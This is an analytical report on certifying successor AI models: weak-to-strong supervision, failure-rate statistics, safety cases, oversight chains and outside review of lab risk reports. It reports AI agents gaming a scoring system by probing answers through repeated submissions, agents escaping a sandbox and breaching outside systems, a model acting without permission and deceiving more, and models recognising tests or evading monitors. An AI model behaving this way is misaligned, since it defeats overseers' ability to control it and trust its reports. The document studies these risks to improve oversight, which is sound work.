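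First, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.6, then worked in separate sandboxes and shared their findings on a forum. After five days and 800 agent-hours, they reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The scores aren't a fair comparison of human and AI inventiveness, because the people were tuning known methods while the agents were free to invent new ones. Giving each agent a different research direction also helped, because agents without one soon converged on the same few ideas.

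One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be right. Suppose the teacher says that reply A is better, and it is right 70% of the time on examples like this one. The strong model's own first guess gives A only a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.37,

so the method treats B as the more likely answer. It trains the student on these corrected probabilities, uses the student's predictions to estimate the teacher's errors again, and repeats the process.

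The correction depends on the strong model's initial guesses being useful, which limits how well such methods transfer to other tasks. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to checking maths answers and code, changing only the methods' settings. The best method worked on both tasks. The other worked on maths but failed on code, where the strong model's initial guesses were much worse.

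Anthropic then tried the method with the Bayesian correction on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system. Accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The trial didn't test the best method, which had scored 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect they didn't bring out the model's opinions properly, because they asked only for a one-token choice between A and B.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On maths, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. On code, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models tended to be correct, or ran the code. Some of these shortcuts also worked on the separate, harder test questions, so an ordinary test on unfamiliar data would not have exposed them.

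The agents used other tricks to exploit the scoring system. They could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the PGR each time, so they could work out the true answer to a question by changing that one prediction and checking whether the score rose. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. They also trained with many random seeds, kept the luckiest model, and used it to train the next one.

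None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the system, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, so the 0.97 is probably too high. The best method's successful transfer to maths and code is better evidence that it works.

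### Judging without ground truth

Calculating PGR requires true labels, which the agents' scoring system had. Without such labels for research plans, a developer would have to choose a training method on tasks with known answers and hope that it also worked on the plans. The failures on code and in production show why this is risky. Anthropic could see those failures because it had answers to test against. On research plans, a student that had only learned to reproduce its teacher's judgments might look like a success.

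How often a student model agrees with its teacher doesn't determine which of them is more accurate. Suppose the teacher is right on 80% of plans and the student agrees with it on 80%. The student is right on 100% of plans if every disagreement corrects one of the teacher's mistakes, but on only 60% if every disagreement introduces a new one.

A judge trained this way can still help find plans that deserve an expert's attention, especially those where it disagrees with its teacher. It shouldn't decide a promotion alone without evidence from the same kind of work. Experts could grade a random sample of plans from both the incumbent and the candidate, but they might miss the same flaws as the teacher whose labels trained the judge. For some plans, the developer could run the proposed experiments and see whether they work. This is slow and expensive, but the results don't depend on any judge's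 assessment of the plan.

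## What a certificate for a successor can guarantee

Even if a pipeline graded all 300 research plans correctly, it would know only how good those plans were. A certificate makes a claim about work the candidate hasn't done yet, so it has to state exactly what it covers. Suppose a developer wants to guarantee that the candidate in the running example won't delete users' files without permission. The certificate needs five parts:

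| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The candidate deletes files without permission in at most 1 in 1,000 sessions |
| Task distribution | Coding sessions like those the company's staff ran last month, with the same tools and token budget |
| Allowed error | A candidate that fails more often than this has at most a 5% chance of passing |
| Assumptions | The grader notices every deletion, and the candidate behaves in tests as it does in real use |
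| Who checked | An outside evaluator ran the sessions and tested the grader on planted deletions |

A certificate needs to state its task distribution, so that a hospital can tell whether the certified limit applies to its own records system, and its assumptions, so that people know what to recheck when something changes. It covers only the checkpoint and harness that the evaluator tested. If the pipeline promotes a new model every week, the certificate lasts a week, unless the developer repeats the tests or can show that the change doesn't affect the claim.

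### The rule of three

Suppose the candidate completes *n* test sessions without deleting a file. If its true failure rate is *p* and the sessions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean sessions, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. A model that failed that often would delete files 10,000 times in 10 million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 3,000 sessions aren't enough to show that. Lowering the limit to 1 in a million would take 3 million clean sessions. A single failure in the original 3,000 would raise the limit from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 630.

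The 95% confidence level describes how reliable the test is, not how likely a particular candidate is to meet the certified failure rate. Suppose a pipeline tests 20 candidates that each fail 1 time in 1,000, and each has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. On average, one of them will have a clean record.

The limit holds only if real use resembles the test. Three thousand routine bug fixes are weak evidence about what the candidate will do when a user asks it to clear space on a full disk. If the grader detects only half of all deletions, the limit doubles to 1 in 500. If the candidate recognises 60% of the tests and always behaves well in them, only 1,200 sessions tested its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to 1 in 400. With both problems, the limit is 1 in 200. A developer rarely knows either percentage.

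Testing alone can't show that a successor meets the safety standards expected of other dangerous technologies. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) cites a US requirement that aircraft have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 300,000 hours without a fatality, or 34 years of continuous flight. Aviation regulators therefore also rely on evidence about how manufacturers design and build an aircraft.

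### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence that someone can check. For an AI model, the argument usually takes one or more of three forms:

- Inability: the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried.
- Safeguards: the model might be able to cause the harm, but monitoring, sandboxes (isolated computing environments) or limits on its access would stop it.
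- Trustworthiness: the model wouldn't try to cause the harm, even if it could.

An argument from inability is the simplest because it doesn't depend on the model's goals, but it is also the first to fail because the pipeline is built to make each successor more capable. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra system might have reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A certificate could then no longer safely rely on Astra being unable to carry out a serious cyberattack. Even before a model reaches such a threshold, sandbagging can make it look less capable than it is.

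Safeguards can keep working after a developer can no longer argue that a model is incapable of causing harm, but a more capable model is also better at finding gaps in them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test, compromised outside accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system. This is a sensible test, but a candidate stronger than those models may find a way out that they missed.

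Safeguards can also fail without the model causing it. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons requests had been off for 11 months on platforms where contractors graded Claude's answers. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the filters and the log of their alerts. About 50,000 contractors had access and generated nearly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan them all, and a manual review of the flagged exchanges from outside the company found no clearly worrying misuse. After this and a second lapse, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible". The filters had been off since May 2025 and were still off when the company published its previous risk report in February 2026.

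An argument from trustworthiness doesn't require the model to be weak, so it could in principle support certifying a successor far more capable than its evaluator. But evidence of trustworthiness is hard to find. Good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence if the candidate recognises that it is being tested, and recent models do so more often. Anthropic warns in its own risk report that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than its researchers believe, and may also understand more about how the company monitors them, as Kumari describes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

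Combining the arguments helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate would attempt serious harm and a 10% chance that the safeguards would miss it. If these are independent, the combined risk is 1%. But a model that is good at deception could both pass the alignment tests and evade the monitors, which would bring the combined risk closer to 10%.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company admits it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unplanned behaviour.

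### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a detailed argument of this kind. One section considers whether a misaligned model could misuse its access inside an organisation, for example by sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. It mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2", which was slightly more capable overall. Anthropic concludes that the risk is low and supports this with eight claims.

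Anthropic first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight without leaving signs of it. Much of the case depends on this claim. Several later claims treat the absence of observed sabotage as evidence that there was none, which would be very weak evidence if a model could hide its sabotage.

The next three claims concern trustworthiness. Anthropic argues that the misalignment it already knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in particular situations. Part of the evidence is that earlier Anthropic models, which had similar training, showed no severe misalignment of the pervasive kind. This evidence is reasonable when a successor differs only slightly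 from its predecessors, but much weaker when the pipeline can invent new training methods.

Anthropic also argues that a model would probably need several attempts to do serious harm, and that its monitors would probably catch at least one. If each attempt had a 30% chance of detection, there would be a 97% chance of detecting at least one of ten independent attempts. The argument doesn't cover a single attempt that does irreversible damage, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, so the report treats irreversible threats separately. Anthropic is less confident about a model that is misaligned throughout its behaviour without anyone knowing. In that case, it considers preventing a catastrophe only "somewhat likely".

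The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, and that there is little risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned. Anthropic also lists four ways the whole argument could be wrong. The models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, they may recognise more tests, or misalignment in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. At least the first and third become more likely as models become more capable, so Anthropic can't simply reuse this safety case for a successor.

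Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the section before publication, with access to many internal messages, confidential documents and the company's code. Clubic reports that the review took 24 minutes. It described the section as honest and broadly accurate, but criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts justified, because a mechanism for excluding data had repeatedly failed. The review was useful because it identified a specific problem that people could check. The general approval is worth much less because Mythos 5 was one of the two models under assessment.

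### Approval over generations

Using a model to assess its own safety case is an extreme version of a more common plan, in which each approved model judges its successor. People check the first model carefully, the first model checks the second, and so on. This plan is attractive because no judge has to assess a model much more capable than itself.

If each approval is right 95% of the time, errors are independent, and one mistake ruins everything after it, the chance that ten approvals are all right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The chance falls to about half after 13 or 14 approvals. For a 95% chance of no mistakes over ten generations, each approval would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. By the rule of three, it would take around 600 approvals without a mistake to show that a process is that reliable. REUSE keeps the total error for a whole run within a fixed limit, but it needs a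 large test set with correct answers.

Engels and colleagues model this plan as a series of games between a Guard, which tries to oversee, and a stronger model called Houdini, which tries to defeat the oversight. Each model has one Elo rating for playing as Guard and another for playing as Houdini. If these are *G* and *H*, the Guard wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal and 91% of the time when it has a 400-point lead. Each model also has a general rating, which the researchers base on results from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. A model's rating in a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rises in a straight line with its general rating. It levels off when extra ability no longer helps, as when two perfect players play noughts and crosses.

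For oversight in *n* steps, the researchers divide the gap in general ability into *n* equal parts. The first Guard oversees a slightly stronger Houdini, a model of that strength becomes the next Guard, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the total chance of success is the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Suppose the final Houdini is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, but the two are equally good at the game itself. This means that a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability, perhaps because hiding a flaw is harder than finding one. If both game ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, the Guard's lead in every step is 400 − 400/*n*:

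| Number of steps | Guard's lead in each step | Chance of success per step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 points | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 267 points | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 300 points | 85% | 52% |
| 10 | 360 points | 89% | 31% |

Going from one step to two adds 200 points to the Guard's lead, which more than makes up for the second chance to fail. Going from three to four adds only 33 points, too few to make up for the fourth chance to fail. However small the steps become, the lead never exceeds 400 points, so each step still fails at least 1 time in 11. Small steps reduce the risk from the gap in ability, but the risk of misjudging a model of equal ability remains and recurs at every step.

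Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is always best when Guards have no advantage at equal ability. For example, with a gap of 400 points in both general ability and the game, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed 6% of the time.

They also estimated ratings for real language models in four games, then calculated the chance of success across a 400-point general gap, using the best number of steps for each game:

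| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the right side after hearing both | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is the highest, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, while a Guard playing at random in the other games would almost never win. Success generally became less likely as the gap grew.

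Extra ability helps different sides in different games. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the auditor, mainly because stronger attackers produced more working backdoors, not because they hid them better. An oversight method should ideally favour the overseer from the start and increase that advantage as both sides improve.

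These percentages aren't forecasts for a real pipeline. The models were following instructions to deceive, and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. The researchers also tested only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains by assuming the steps were independent.

Real approvals probably aren't independent, so the chain could be safer or more dangerous than the formula implies. If there is a 5% chance that all ten judges share a fatal blind spot, and they otherwise make no mistakes, the whole chain succeeds 95% of the time, not 60%. But if each approved model is a slightly worse judge than the last, so that reliability falls by one percentage point per generation from 95% to 86%, the chance that all ten approvals are right is only 37%.

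The formula also assumes that nobody can undo a bad approval. If a separate check caught half of the bad approvals before the bad model judged its successor, ten generations would succeed 78% of the time. People could do this by testing every new model on a fixed set of cases that no earlier model had graded. The developer would also have to keep the last trusted model and be able to return to it. Approving models less often helps too, but only if the jumps in ability between approvals don't grow too much.

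### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On September 28, after a report in The Wall Street Journal, it confirmed that it would not do so. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them, but it sometimes continued without asking permission, or used outside tools and services when this could be unsafe.

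*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI plans to investigate what caused the regression.

The improvement and the regression may have the same cause. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks encourages it to get past obstacles, including missing permissions. Jain told the Journal that it is still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through ordinary problems.

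The decision shows that OpenAI's alignment tests can stop a release, even a month before launch. Their strictness is harder to judge because Jain's public remarks described the standard without giving a number. GPT-6.2 Astra also had a problem with incomplete reports, but OpenAI released it. It may have improved enough on the other problems to justify release. Outsiders could have checked this if OpenAI had published a numerical requirement in advance.

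### Release rules and their critics

OpenAI's formal rules are in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. If a model reaches the High threshold for a dangerous capability, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks before deploying it. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds.

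In November, OpenAI described a three-stage process in which models first work in sandboxes, then are used by staff, and then are released to the public. A model needs a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI has started to use safety cases and to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It admits that this slows releases. Early on, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. As a model gains wider access, it relies more on the model's own alignment, along with controls on the surrounding system. The model's trustworthiness therefore matters most when a mistake would affect the most people, although evidence of trustworthiness is the hardest to obtain.

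Some of OpenAI's proposals address problems with that evidence. In September, it recommended that developers measure how often a model recognises tests and block further work if the rate exceeds a set limit. It also advised keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions and hiding a model's reasoning from automated graders during training, so that the model doesn't learn to conceal bad intentions from them.

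OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later proposed that companies share a set of capability thresholds and prove that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, the exponential of a model's average loss per token. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify the scores that OpenAI has published, and the proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

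David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in the autumn of 2026 because he thought AI companies weren't nearly careful enough. In the essay that thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argues that specific rules or new laws won't be enough unless the companies' culture changes. His criticism matters for certification because a safety case depends on staff who look for evidence against it as well as for it.

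The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in 2026, relies less on fixed rules than its predecessors. It provides for a risk report every three to six months, a public plan for future safety work, and points at which senior executives, the board or the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can veto a major advance in capability. It no longer contains the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

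The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin also criticised Anthropic for dropping these commitments and objected to a separate compliance framework that, he says, contains no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Such rules matter for automated development because a model can help build its successor long before the public gets access to either. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the Center for AI Safety published a statement about Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the company's stock market launch in November, and it attracted more than 1,000 signatures.

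Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. In a reply that thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he argues that the company has repeatedly accepted commercial losses for safety. For example, it had Mythos-class models in February but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Like the withheld Astra model, this is evidence that the company will delay a release, but outsiders can't infer from it what would make Anthropic delay the next one.

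Passing a requirement proves much less if the company can revise it after seeing how a candidate performed. Some flexibility is still useful, because nobody can write good rules for abilities that don't exist yet. Between its February and August reports, Anthropic changed its thresholds for both automated AI research and biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be improvements, but readers need to know whether the company made them before or after it had the results.

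Comparing companies is also difficult. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI used 65 criteria to determine what the safety frameworks of 12 companies commit them to. They point out that new legislation increasingly treats these frameworks as a way to hold companies accountable, which works only if the commitments are specific enough to tell when a company has broken them.

### What outside evaluators can see

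An outside evaluator can check a company's argument, its evidence or both. Anthropic tried this in October 2025, when it published a risk report with an internal review and an independent one by METR. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". In early 2026, METR ran its own pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

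In May 2026, an outside review by METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

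A review's value also depends on what the reviewers can see. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they had only the internal version of the August report. Reviewers who see only a report can find a gap in its argument, but they can't discover that a filter has been off for 11 months. Anthropic could also have removed passages from the review or blocked it, though it did neither.

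METR had much better access for a second project of about 11 weeks, in which it examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The evaluators agree with Anthropic in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but they think Anthropic may already have crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, went further in a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. She thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

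Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster and so increase the danger. That is a fair reason to withhold technical details, but withholding them means the public has to trust METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

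METR's funding gives some grounds for that trust. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. But it accepts free use of the companies' models and depends on the companies for access, which they could refuse in future.

Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that six METR employees will have access similar to what the company's own risk team has. Anthropic can't block their findings, and it can remove only information in categories set in advance. The evaluators still won't see user data, legal information or details of the models' architecture. If a successor differs from its predecessor mainly in its architecture, they will have to judge it by its behaviour and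 by whatever Anthropic tells them about the change.
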